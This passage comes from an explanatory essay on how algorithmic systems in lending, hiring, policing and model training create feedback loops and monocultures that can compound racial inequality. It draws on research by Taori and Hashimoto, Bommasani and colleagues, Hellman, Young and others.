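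Competition between systems produces a more obvious unfairness. Imagine that a recruiter and a household-goods company both bid to show an advertisement to the same person, and that the household-goods company always outbids the recruiter. If p is the chance that the household-goods company bids and q is the chance that the recruiter does, the person sees the job advertisement with a probability of:

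(1 − p) × q

Suppose the recruiter bids for half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, while the other company bids for 60 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. Then 20 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair bidders can produce this kind of result whatever rule decides who wins. They also cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were also competing to reach women.

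The recruiter could respond by bidding more for women. The averages for men and women would then match, but if the household-goods company bids highest for new mothers, the extra advertisements would all go to other women. The recruiter may have no data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid collecting it. One fix is to choose at random, before either advertiser bids, which of them may consider each person. This preserves each advertiser's fairness but shows fewer advertisements overall.

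None of this is a feedback loop yet. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that decisions often run in a chain: test scores affect college admission, which affects employment. The chain becomes a loop only if the final outcome changes the information used at the first stage. For example, an applicant rejected by the interview program gains no work experience and may return next year with a weaker résumé. Dwork and Ilvento suggest something similar for the mothers, whose careers may stall if they keep missing job advertisements.

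Testing each part separately therefore cannot establish that a system is fair. A system with an unfair part may also be fair overall, because a later part may offset an earlier one. In Allegheny County, staff who could overrule the child-welfare algorithm roughly halved the racial gap it would have produced alone.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's output can also reach later training data indirectly, by changing what happens to people. Researchers call this performative prediction, and Perdomo and colleagues developed its mathematics in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a cycle in which a model's predictions influence its surroundings, the surroundings produce new data, and developers retrain the model on that data.

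Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest causes some borrowers to default. Let f be the predicted default rate and d the actual one:

d = 0.10 + 0.5f

If the bank predicts that 10 percent of borrowers will default, 15 percent do. It retrains on that result and predicts 15 percent, and then 17.5 percent default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 20 percent, where it matches the actual default rate and retraining no longer changes it. A prediction of 20 percent is therefore a performatively stable point. The prediction causes half of those defaults, because only 10 percent of borrowers would default if the bank priced its loans expecting no defaults.

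In this version the loop closes a racial gap over time. If two groups are identical but the bank begins by predicting a default rate of 5 percent for one and 35 percent for the other, the difference halves in each round and both predictions approach 20 percent. The loop raises everyone's default rate but corrects the bank's false belief that the groups differ. The gap would grow only if the coefficient were above 1 instead of 0.5.

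The result changes if the bank uses a cut-off. Suppose the bank charges a low rate when it predicts at most 15 percent defaults and a high rate otherwise, and that 10 percent of borrowers default at the low rate and 20 percent at the high one. The bank starts by predicting 10 percent for people with long credit files and 20 percent for people with thin ones, although the two groups would default equally often on the same terms. Both predictions come true, so retraining confirms them every year and a calibration test would detect no error. As with the subprime trap, this race-blind rule produces a racial gap if Black borrowers are more likely to have thin files.

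Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible in principle, however the predictions affect the outcome, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore a poor defence for using a model whose predictions affect people.

Some predictions become wrong because people act on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, since drivers who expect a jam may take another road. In medicine, this is often the aim, because a doctor who learns that a patient is at risk tries to prevent the illness. If treatment keeps high-risk patients well and the hospital trains new software on the results without recording the treatment, the software may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

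### Training on model-made data

Developers may also train a model directly on labels, text or pictures that an earlier model made. The bias in the data does not necessarily grow each time, and Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out when it stabilizes in *Data Feedback Loops*.

Their example is a set of photographs of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which is which. Software that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse and is right 67 percent of the time. Software that answers "nurse" for a random two-thirds is right only 56 percent of the time, but it keeps the original proportions. If both sets of labels go onto the internet and into the next model's training data, only the more accurate software increases the share of nurses. Choosing the most likely answer is a sensible, neutral rule for one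 photograph, but it distorts the collection when applied repeatedly.

Suppose a model's output is always δ points more biased than its training data, and that models label a share x of all new data while people label the rest without error. Let b be the extra bias in the training data once it has settled. The model's output then has an extra bias of b + δ, and that output makes up a share x of the data, so:

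b = x(b + δ)

b + δ = δ / (1 − x)

The total extra bias is at most twice what a single model adds if models label half of the new data, and at most five times if they label 80 percent. Without any human labels, there is no limit. These limits come from a formula equivalent to the one Taori and Hashimoto prove as an upper bound.

Researchers tested for a feedback loop by repeatedly retraining models on growing datasets in which models had labelled 50 or 80 percent of the new examples. The first test used small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when models labelled 50 percent of the new examples, and by 0.8 points when they labelled 80 percent. The model's accuracy improved because it had more data.

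Another test used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where about 70 percent of the people pictured were women, the first model labelled 90 percent as women. With δ at 20 points, the formula permits anything up to 100 percent even when people label half the data. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women reached 95 percent when the model labelled half the data and 97 percent when it labelled 80 percent. In activities with mostly men, that share fell. Feedback added at most 7 points to the first model's 20-point error, so an auditor who blamed feedback for the whole gap would have missed its main source.

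In text generation, feedback increased repetition more when the model searched for the likeliest wording than when it picked words at random according to their probability. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early language model, for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With random picking, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per passage. With the search method, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the predicted limit. Toxic language did not increase with either method, and with the search method it fell from 14.5 to 11.5 percent of passages. The first model was already less toxic than its training data, and feedback pushed it further in that direction.

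Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested the harsher case with no fresh human data by training chains of image classifiers, each of which learned from its predecessor's labels. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations and the results became less fair. In another test, the classifiers had to identify gender from photographs of faces of seven racial groups. Accuracy fell from 57 percent to chance within ten generations, and the gap in accuracy between groups grew by about 10 points. This result is the most relevant to race, but it is weak evidence because the initial accuracy was little better than chance.

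Wyllie and colleagues also trained chains of image generators on one another's pictures. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group, defined by gender, disappeared completely. In the set with seven racial groups, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups stayed the same. They found it hard to predict which group would dominate.

Using real data for half of the training greatly slowed the decline, as Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests. But the formula assumes the human data stay the same. Wyllie and colleagues add that people a model serves badly may stop using it, which would make the remaining human data less representative too. They also tried giving each group equal weight during training. This made the classifiers fairer in the simpler tests but not in the test with seven racial groups, where the first generator had produced too few faces from most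 groups.

Their most useful finding for an auditor is that the classifiers' decline was visible only in comparison with the original data. When judged against the previous model's labels, the classifiers seemed nearly 100 percent accurate and almost perfectly fair. Anyone checking for this kind of loop therefore needs a set of examples that no model in the chain has labelled.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a small language model and about 28,000 professional biographies. The model learned from the human biographies, wrote its own, trained on those and repeated the process five times. After each round, the researchers calculated a gap score for how unevenly it recognised the correct profession for men and women. When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When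 the model saw only a few real biographies as examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness suffers before a model's general quality does. The first round supports this, because the gap widened while scores on a general knowledge test barely moved. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. In the version where the gap closed again, the knowledge score dropped from 42 to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The model may have treated men and women more equally partly because it was getting worse at recognising anyone's profession. Meanwhile, its ability to predict its own training text kept improving, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen steady progress.

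In all of these experiments, the researchers built the loop themselves. The results show which conditions make bias grow, but not how much it has grown in software that people use. Developers of at least one real product have taken the risk seriously. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began to watermark the company's machine translations because they feared its translation software would learn from its own output.

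### Many institutions with the same model

When the landlord, the insurer and the employer shared one score, the gap between the groups' rates of rejection by all three grew. The ratio between those rates can shrink, however. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject the same person is 0.1³ in group A and 0.15³ in group B, a ratio of about 3.4. If they share one score and make identical mistakes, the chances are 10 and 15 percent, a ratio of 1.5.

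| Wrongly rejected by | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lender | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| All three, with independent mistakes | 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.24 points | 3.4 |
| All three, with a shared model | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |

When lenders share a model, the number of creditworthy people rejected by every lender, out of 100,000 people in each group, rises from 100 to 10,000 in group A and from about 340 to 15,000 in group B. The absolute gap between the groups grows about twentyfold, but the ratio falls. The ratio alone would make sharing a model look fairer, so claims about shared models should include both measures.

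The example is not a loop, because nothing in it leads back to its start, but it could strengthen one. Pooled credit records can correct a lender's mistaken rejection only if another lender approves the applicant, and none of them does when all three use the same model.

The standard theoretical treatment of the problem is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). It shows that employers who rely on a common algorithm can collectively make worse hires, because when one firm overlooks a good candidate, another is no longer likely to notice them. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Even if the total loss is small, the people whom every employer rejects could still lose a lot.

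Institutions can reject the same people even when they buy different products. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that this can happen when models share components, such as the same training data. Toups and colleagues (2023) reported such uniform outcomes among machine-learning systems already in use.

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from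 different companies. Improvement therefore seems to make models' remaining mistakes more alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and good models might reasonably prefer them.

### Shared models in hiring

To see how these similarities affect job seekers, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Choosing different models did not make the firms' decisions independent, although some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

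A second simulation gave each firm one position to fill, so the number of people hired could not depend on the software. Applicants who got offers did better when all firms used the same model, because the favourites could choose among several offers. Making 30 applications instead of one raised a person's chance of a job about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random, but only about twofold when they shared a model. A shared model might therefore help people who have little time to apply. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity.

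*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared racial groups, which Kim and colleagues did not do. Ten language models from different developers each had to choose between two invented candidates for an interview. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If every model had an independent, even chance of preferring either candidate, about 1 percent of candidates would be excluded.

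They tested every model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent before and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent after. The gap between the most and least excluded groups therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8, the same pattern as with the three lenders.

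Most of the new agreement between models was about candidates' qualifications rather than their identity. After post-training, the match between a candidate's background and the job explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3 percent. Demographic signals explained less than 2 percent before and after. Some of the extra exclusion is what better judgement would produce. The difference between groups came mainly from age. The models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

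The models tended to favour Black candidates, so this experiment doesn't support the claim that language models would spread a bias against Black applicants across the job market. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the models were small and freely available, and were given short profiles instead of full résumés. Most importantly, the Black and white candidates had identical work histories, so the experiment, like an ordinary audit, could not detect systemic discrimination.

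For comparison, Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which American employers contacted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones. The gap varied widely between firms, so an applicant could in effect avoid the most biased employers by applying elsewhere. If most firms adopted models with similar preferences, the average bias might be no larger but would be harder to avoid.

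Employers are already using such tools. Bone and colleagues cite a British survey in which 62 percent of companies used AI in hiring. Chien and colleagues list a lawsuit, still pending in May 2025, in which the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. The check in the opening table would be most informative for a shared screening tool like this, but an investigator would need to match the same applicants across many employers, which audits of one employer at a time cannot do.

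Applicants use language models too, to write their résumés, so one model makes decisions based on another's output. Kim and colleagues say their study does not measure the effects of this.

### Models that grade other models

AI developers and researchers already have language models make decisions based on other models' outputs when they use one model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so mistakes the two models share distort the grades.

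Suppose a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly and grades a model that answers 70 percent correctly. Both are right on 65 percent of the questions and wrong on 15 percent, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 15. The judge approves answers that match its own, which are the 65 percent that are right and another 9 percent that are wrong, so it gives the model a score of 74 percent. It also rejects the 5 percent that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

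By contrast, the judge underrates a model more accurate than itself. If the second model is 90 percent accurate, and both are right on 77 percent of the questions and both wrong on 7 percent, the judge scores the second model at about 81 percent. In real test data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

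This becomes a loop if developers use the grades to choose training examples for the next model, and that model later serves as a judge. Developers would then keep answers that repeat the judge's mistakes and discard correct answers that it graded as wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test such a loop. They recommend checking each judge's grades for each model against answers known to be correct, which would expose the mistakes the two share.

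## Judging where the comparison with structural racism fails

A developer who trains on another model's grades, a landlord who trusts a screening score and an employer who rejects everyone with a record all rely on judgements they did not make and usually cannot check. This is the best reason for comparing AI systems with structural racism. Each operator follows a rule that suits its own purpose, records pass between them, and nobody is responsible for the combined result. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that algorithms that control access to jobs and credit have begun to "function less like technical instruments and more like institutions". On this view, unfairness in connected systems can come from their interactions as well as from any single prediction.

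When institutions use AI tools, the tools are part of whatever structure exists. A landlord who buys a SafeRent Score is as much a part of the housing market as one who phones the applicant's last landlord. The claim that needs testing is that AI systems that share data behave like racially unequal institutions, so that sociologists' findings about institutions also apply to them.

### Origin and interests

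American institutions became racially unequal through deliberate choices. Election officials and the FHA used race as a criterion, openly or under a thin disguise, and Feagin and Bonilla-Silva both argue that white people had an interest in the result. Unlike Southern registrars, a scoring formula has no interests and will not look for a new way to exclude people after a court bans the old one.

But the people who own and use the formula may well have interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How does structural racism impact on data and AI?* (2021) asks whether an algorithm that looks for benefit fraud is there to help claimants or to cut costs. A company that sells tenant scores to landlords has more reason to prevent missed rent than to prevent mistaken refusals. These motives are commercial rather than racial, but they can keep a rule in place.

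A loop also doesn't need a racist origin to keep running. The two-institution model behaved the same way whatever had created the first gap. Origin matters more for deciding who owes compensation and for predicting whether a repair will last. If nobody benefits from the faulty rule, the rule's owner may be glad to replace it.

### Losses that a corrected record does not restore

Institutions pass on wealth, places to live and health as well as data. Suppose a lender refuses a family a mortgage on a $200,000 house because of a false record, and house prices rise by 4 percent a year. After ten years the credit bureau deletes the error. The family can borrow again, but the house now costs $296,000. Some of the damage happens before there is any record to correct, since Bakker and colleagues traced much of the variation in repayment to where people grew up.

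A loop that stays inside software is easier to undo. If a series of image classifiers has been trained on one another's mistakes, a developer who kept the original photographs can discard the classifiers and start again. This advantage disappears once a model's output is used to decide something about a person. Mikhail Arroyo waited more than a year for his apartment, and correcting the screening report could not undo that delay.

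### Inspection

Researchers can rerun a model with one rule changed, which nobody can do with a city's housing market. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models assess applicants by how they play a set of online games.

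American guidelines, which apply to each job separately, call for scrutiny when a group is selected less than four-fifths as often as the most-selected group. Researchers from pymetrics had found no racial gap that large. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data fell short of the standard for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions.

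Bommasani and colleagues then ran every model on every applicant, including for jobs the person had never applied for. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. But the models' rejections overlapped, so applicants would have to submit 25 applications each to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

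Rerunning a model shows what it would have recommended, but not what would have happened to the person afterwards. If a researcher reruns PredPol with a different formula, the input data still comes from crimes that officers found while following the old formula. Most of a social feedback loop lies outside the software, and that part is no easier to rerun than a housing market.

The result of an inspection also depends on what the researcher compares the model with. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared the tool with its data and found that it made the racial bias worse, then compared it with a modified model and found that fairness constraints could correct some of the distortion. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination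 by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that people may instead compare an algorithm with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with imaginary decisions in a world without discrimination. A tool could do better than the judges it advises and still fall far short of that ideal.

Secrecy often prevents any comparison, as with the Border Patrol's targeting teams. Even Bommasani and colleagues worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their access ended in December 2025. Older institutions can be easier to study. Economists could examine the HOLC maps 80 years later because the maps survived, but if a company deletes an old model, no one can rerun it.

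### Pace

Shared AI models can be corrected faster than the rules and attitudes that sustain structural racism. The Federal Housing Administration had insured mortgages for more than three decades before Congress banned racial discrimination in mortgage lending. Developers replace language models within months, and a company can change a shared model for all its customers on the same day. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that each screened applicants for more than one company. Correcting one of these models would help applicants at several companies at once, while landlords who distrust housing vouchers have to change their minds one by one.

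An error can spread just as quickly. The pymetrics models handled nearly 3,000 applications a day, so an update to all of them that wrongly rejected an extra 2 percent would turn away about 1,700 more applications within a month. Human decision-makers are less consistent, which sometimes helps. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, one person describes finding housing only after speaking to Black property managers who looked beyond a credit score. This is a single account, but Allegheny County's child-welfare staff also reduced a racial gap by overruling an algorithm.

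Old records can stay in use after a model is replaced. pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly one afternoon could therefore have those results used in applications to other employers for most of a year, even if pymetrics updated its models in the meantime.

The age of the data can affect the pace of change as much as the software does. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, a hot-spot map based on a year or more of crime records changed most slowly in six of the eight settings, measured by how equally police were distributed across neighbourhoods. A force whose map changes slowly has longer to notice a problem, but would presumably also wait longer for a correction to take effect.

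### Evidence of a loop across several sectors

No published study appears to have measured a closed loop across AI systems in several sectors, such as policing, credit and housing. Most research is not designed to find one. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) notes that studies usually take the perspective of a single decision-maker, such as a bank or college. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of work on how fairness changes over time, found that most evaluations covered either one setting, such as hiring, or systems that recommend things like music.

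Good evidence is scarce even within one sector. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an earlier review of 21 articles that found little sign of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but also found that few of the studies were of high quality.

The pymetrics study comes closest, because it follows the same people across many employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each decision were independent and carried that same chance of rejection, only about 0.02 percent of these applicants would be rejected all ten times. Some of the difference must come from applicants who suited none of the jobs they chose.

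Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, and found that about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce. They conclude that a shared vendor changes how the job market works. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because researchers give fictitious applicants similar qualifications, while real applicants vary much more.

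The study covers only hiring and does not trace a feedback loop. One could exist, since pymetrics trains each model on at least 50 of the employer's current staff. If people hired on a model's recommendation are later used to train its replacement, the old model's selection patterns would carry over into the new model's training data.

The evidence for feedback loops is better for social institutions than for AI systems, but by less than some writers' confidence suggests. Even in Aneja and Avenancio-León's loop between jail and credit, the link from credit back to jail is doubtful. Someone who says that AI systems reproduce the feedback loops of structural racism is therefore comparing a largely untested loop with a partly tested one.

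### The duty not to compound injustice

Documenting a loop does not settle who should address it, since every institution may have acted reasonably. Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that decision-makers have a duty not to compound an injustice, even if they did not cause it. Someone compounds an injustice by treating it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off.

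Hellman, a legal philosopher, gives the example of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer has a sound actuarial reason to charge Amy more. If it does, being a victim also costs her money. In another example, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer rejects her because she lacks skills. Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility, even though it is not reacting to the injustice itself, because it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them.

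Both decisions rest on accurate information. Better data would help a Black applicant whose arrest record overstates their difference from other applicants because of heavy patrols, but it would not help Aliyah, whose skills really are weaker. Hellman expects cases like Aliyah's to become relatively more important as companies collect better data.

Removing one suspicious input may not help either. Her third example is Darnell, whose low salary results from racial discrimination by employers. A lender worried about this stops using income and lets software find other predictors. The software finds credit history, health and marital status, all of which discrimination may also have affected.

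Other reasons can outweigh the decision-maker's duty, and Hellman accepts that it may change the decision only for applicants who fall slightly short. Competition also makes the duty hard for one insurer to follow alone. Suppose one customer in 100 is an abuse victim, with expected claims of $600 a year, and everyone else's are $200. An insurer that charges everybody the same must charge $204 to cover its claims. A rival that identifies the victims can offer the other 99 customers $200, leaving the first insurer with the victims, whose claims average $600. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and many American states have passed one.

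Lippert-Rasmussen objects in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that some of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from a different duty, concerning proportionality. If so, agreeing that Amy should not pay more is not enough to establish the principle.

The duty suits a loop of neutral rules in that it can apply to each institution separately. But it applies only if there was an injustice, and a racial gap alone does not establish one. Hellman replies that a decision-maker should act on the best available evidence and give the duty more weight when injustice is the more likely cause. The duty's reach is also unclear. In the invented city, a lost job, missed payments and a low credit score come between an arrest and the landlord's refusal, and it is hard to say whether the score is still a "direct effect" of unfair policing.

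### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's account misses a distinction. They imagine two systems that tell police where to go. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. If segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops. Both therefore compound the earlier injustice, yet the camera system seems less unfair.

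Their explanation is that the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice in different ways. To test a piece of evidence, they propose these steps:

1. Identify what makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

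Footage of a robbery passes because, even in a just society, it would show where the robbery happened. Old crime records fail when they predict new crime partly because segregation and lack of investment keep crime in the same districts. Some crime records pass, because pickpockets would work in busy stations in any society, and a run of break-ins on one street would still be a warning.

PredPol's formula uses both kinds of evidence. Its background rate reflects long-standing clusters, and its aftershock term reflects recent incidents. Loi and colleagues count PredPol among the tools that fail, but by their reasoning the aftershock term might pass if a police force used it alone.

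Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues recommend caution with punitive uses, such as sending more patrols, but see a stronger case for supportive uses, such as better street lighting. Allegheny County's housing tool is a supportive use, because a jail record there can help someone get a home. The table compares the two approaches, using cases that Loi and colleagues discuss.

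| Evidence and what someone does with it | Does it compound injustice? | Does the evidence pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Old crime records, to send patrols | Yes | No |
| Footage from evenly spaced cameras, to send patrols | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes caused partly by poverty, to withhold a drug that works less well in diabetics | Yes | Yes |
| Unstable housing, to withhold a drug because the patient may miss appointments | Yes | No |
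| Unstable housing, to offer transport and support | No | No, which strengthens the case for helping |

Loi and colleagues argue that we need only reasonable confidence about what a society without redlining or segregation would look like, in answer to the objection that nobody knows. Eyewitnesses would still see crimes in a just society, but a postcode would probably no longer predict whether someone repays a loan.

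That works for clear cases, but many are a matter of degree. Suppose a crime map lets police anticipate 40 percent of burglaries while patrolling a tenth of the city, and would let them anticipate 25 percent if segregation had never happened. Police who chose places at random would anticipate 10 percent. Half of the map's advantage over random choice therefore comes from segregation, and neither result of a pass-or-fail test describes that well.

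Passing the test also does not rule out a loop. Someone who has just missed several payments would be a risky borrower in any society, so the missed payments probably pass as evidence. A lender who responds by charging a higher interest rate can still cause the next missed payment.

### Responsibility without blame

Hellman's duty and the counterfactual test both assess one decision at a time. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought some injustices cannot be understood this way. In her account, structural injustice exists when social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities. Most of the people involved are pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules.

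Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, retell Young's example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless. Rents are high, she needs a deposit, and her home has to be near her work and suitable for her children. No landlord or agent mistreats her. Her story contains no feedback loop, so calling an AI system structurally unjust in Young's sense does not imply that one exists.

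Ordinary blame requires that people controlled their actions and knew what would result, which is rarely true of those who contribute to structural injustice. Young therefore proposed a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organize with others.

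Lin and Chen apply this to medical AI and conclude that bias can begin before anyone collects data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Money and available data influence which tools developers build. A diagnostic tool for cystic fibrosis could be equally accurate for every racial group and still add to the inequality. Lin and Chen hold nearly everyone responsible, from chief executives and engineers to governments and ordinary users.

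Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, emphasizes powerful companies more. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. After a public outcry, the company supplies a loan algorithm that meets a recognized standard of fairness, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. She still can't afford the rent and is now in debt. The algorithm's fairness matters little while the cause of her trouble continues.

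The example illustrates the point about fairness measures well, but it is less convincing as an example of structural injustice. Young distinguished structural injustice from harm that can be traced to the actions of a particular powerful institution, and Mandy's city has an obvious culprit. Where one company causes most of the harm, ordinary liability may work better than shared responsibility. Young meant shared responsibility to supplement liability, so the two can also apply together.

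Lin and Chen acknowledge several critics of Young. Martha Nussbaum disputes the claim that this kind of responsibility has nothing to do with blame, and others find the idea of sharing it too vague. The vagueness is a serious problem if sharing a responsibility leaves no one with a specific task. Young's four considerations help a little. In Arroyo's case, the court asked only who had caused the refusal. On Young's approach, the screening company would share responsibility for changing the system, and it would have more to do because it has the power to redesign a product that many landlords use.

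## Choosing where to break a loop

A screening company that accepts responsibility for its product still has to decide what to change, and a well-meant change can fail to break the loop or can widen the racial gap. Reskin gives three reasons why discrimination systems resist reform. When one part of the system changes, the other parts tend to reverse the change. Several mechanisms often have the same effect, so if reformers remove one, another takes its place. The groups that benefit from the system also defend it.

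She proposes three main ways to overcome this resistance:

- **Use a leverage point.** On the dry plains east of the Rocky Mountains, farmers could grow little except grass crops such as wheat. Dams and irrigation changed only the water supply, but that made many other crops possible. For racial inequality, Reskin's candidate is residential segregation, because it affects schooling, health care, credit and policing.
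- **Act in several domains at once.** The other parts of the system then cannot undo the change.
- **Isolate one domain from the rest.** Her example is the US Army, which banned racial discrimination from the top and reduced racial inequality among soldiers while it persisted outside.

The historical evidence for these remedies is suggestive but thin. Gaps in earnings and education narrowed after the civil rights laws of the 1960s and early 1970s, but progress had stalled by the end of the 1970s. Reskin blames a piecemeal approach, with separate laws, underfunded agencies and a system that relied on victims to complain. But she also describes increasingly conservative courts and much harsher drug sentences, so the stall had several possible causes. The Army is also an unusual case because it can give orders to its members and control much of their daily lives. Reskin wants a single cabinet-level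 agency to fight discrimination in every domain, though she says politically realistic solutions are "far beyond my expertise".

For someone who has mapped a particular loop, there are five places to intervene.

| Intervention | Loop it suits | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | False or unevenly collected records keep the loop going | Decisions stay the same, or new records recreate the gap |
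| Change the decision rule | The rule causes the outcome it predicts, or its cut-off is in the wrong place | The gap narrows only because the better-off group loses |
| Cut the data link | The record is a poor guide to the decision, and nothing worse will replace it | People with good records start to lose out |
| Add a second route | Rejected people never get a chance to prove themselves | The same people fail on both routes |
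| Repair the underlying condition | An outside cause keeps renewing the gap, or a small setback has large consequences | The gap returns when the support ends |

### Correcting the record

Correction works best when the record is wrong. Mikhail Arroyo's landlord rejected him because of a charge that Pennsylvania later dropped. Credit reports also commonly contain errors. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites a Consumer Reports investigation in which more than a third of participants found a mistake in theirs. A police force can also correct for uneven patrols by filtering the incidents its patrols discover.

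However, a loop can continue even when the records are accurate. If a high interest rate causes someone to miss a payment, the record of the missed payment is correct, and no dispute process will remove it. A correction can also work but have little effect on later institutions' decisions. When bankruptcy records disappeared from people's credit reports, their scores rose sharply but their employment hardly changed. Anyone testing a correction should therefore measure the next institution's decisions as well as the accuracy of the record.

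### Changing the decision rule

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, compare two ways to change a lending loop. A policymaker can move the lender's cut-off, or can reduce the harm that a late payment does to the borrower. In their model, paying on time raises a borrower's chance of paying on time in the next round by k, and paying late lowers it by ck. Rejected applicants stay as they were. If π is the borrower's current chance of paying on time, the expected change is:

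kπ − ck(1 − π) = k[(1 + c)π − c]

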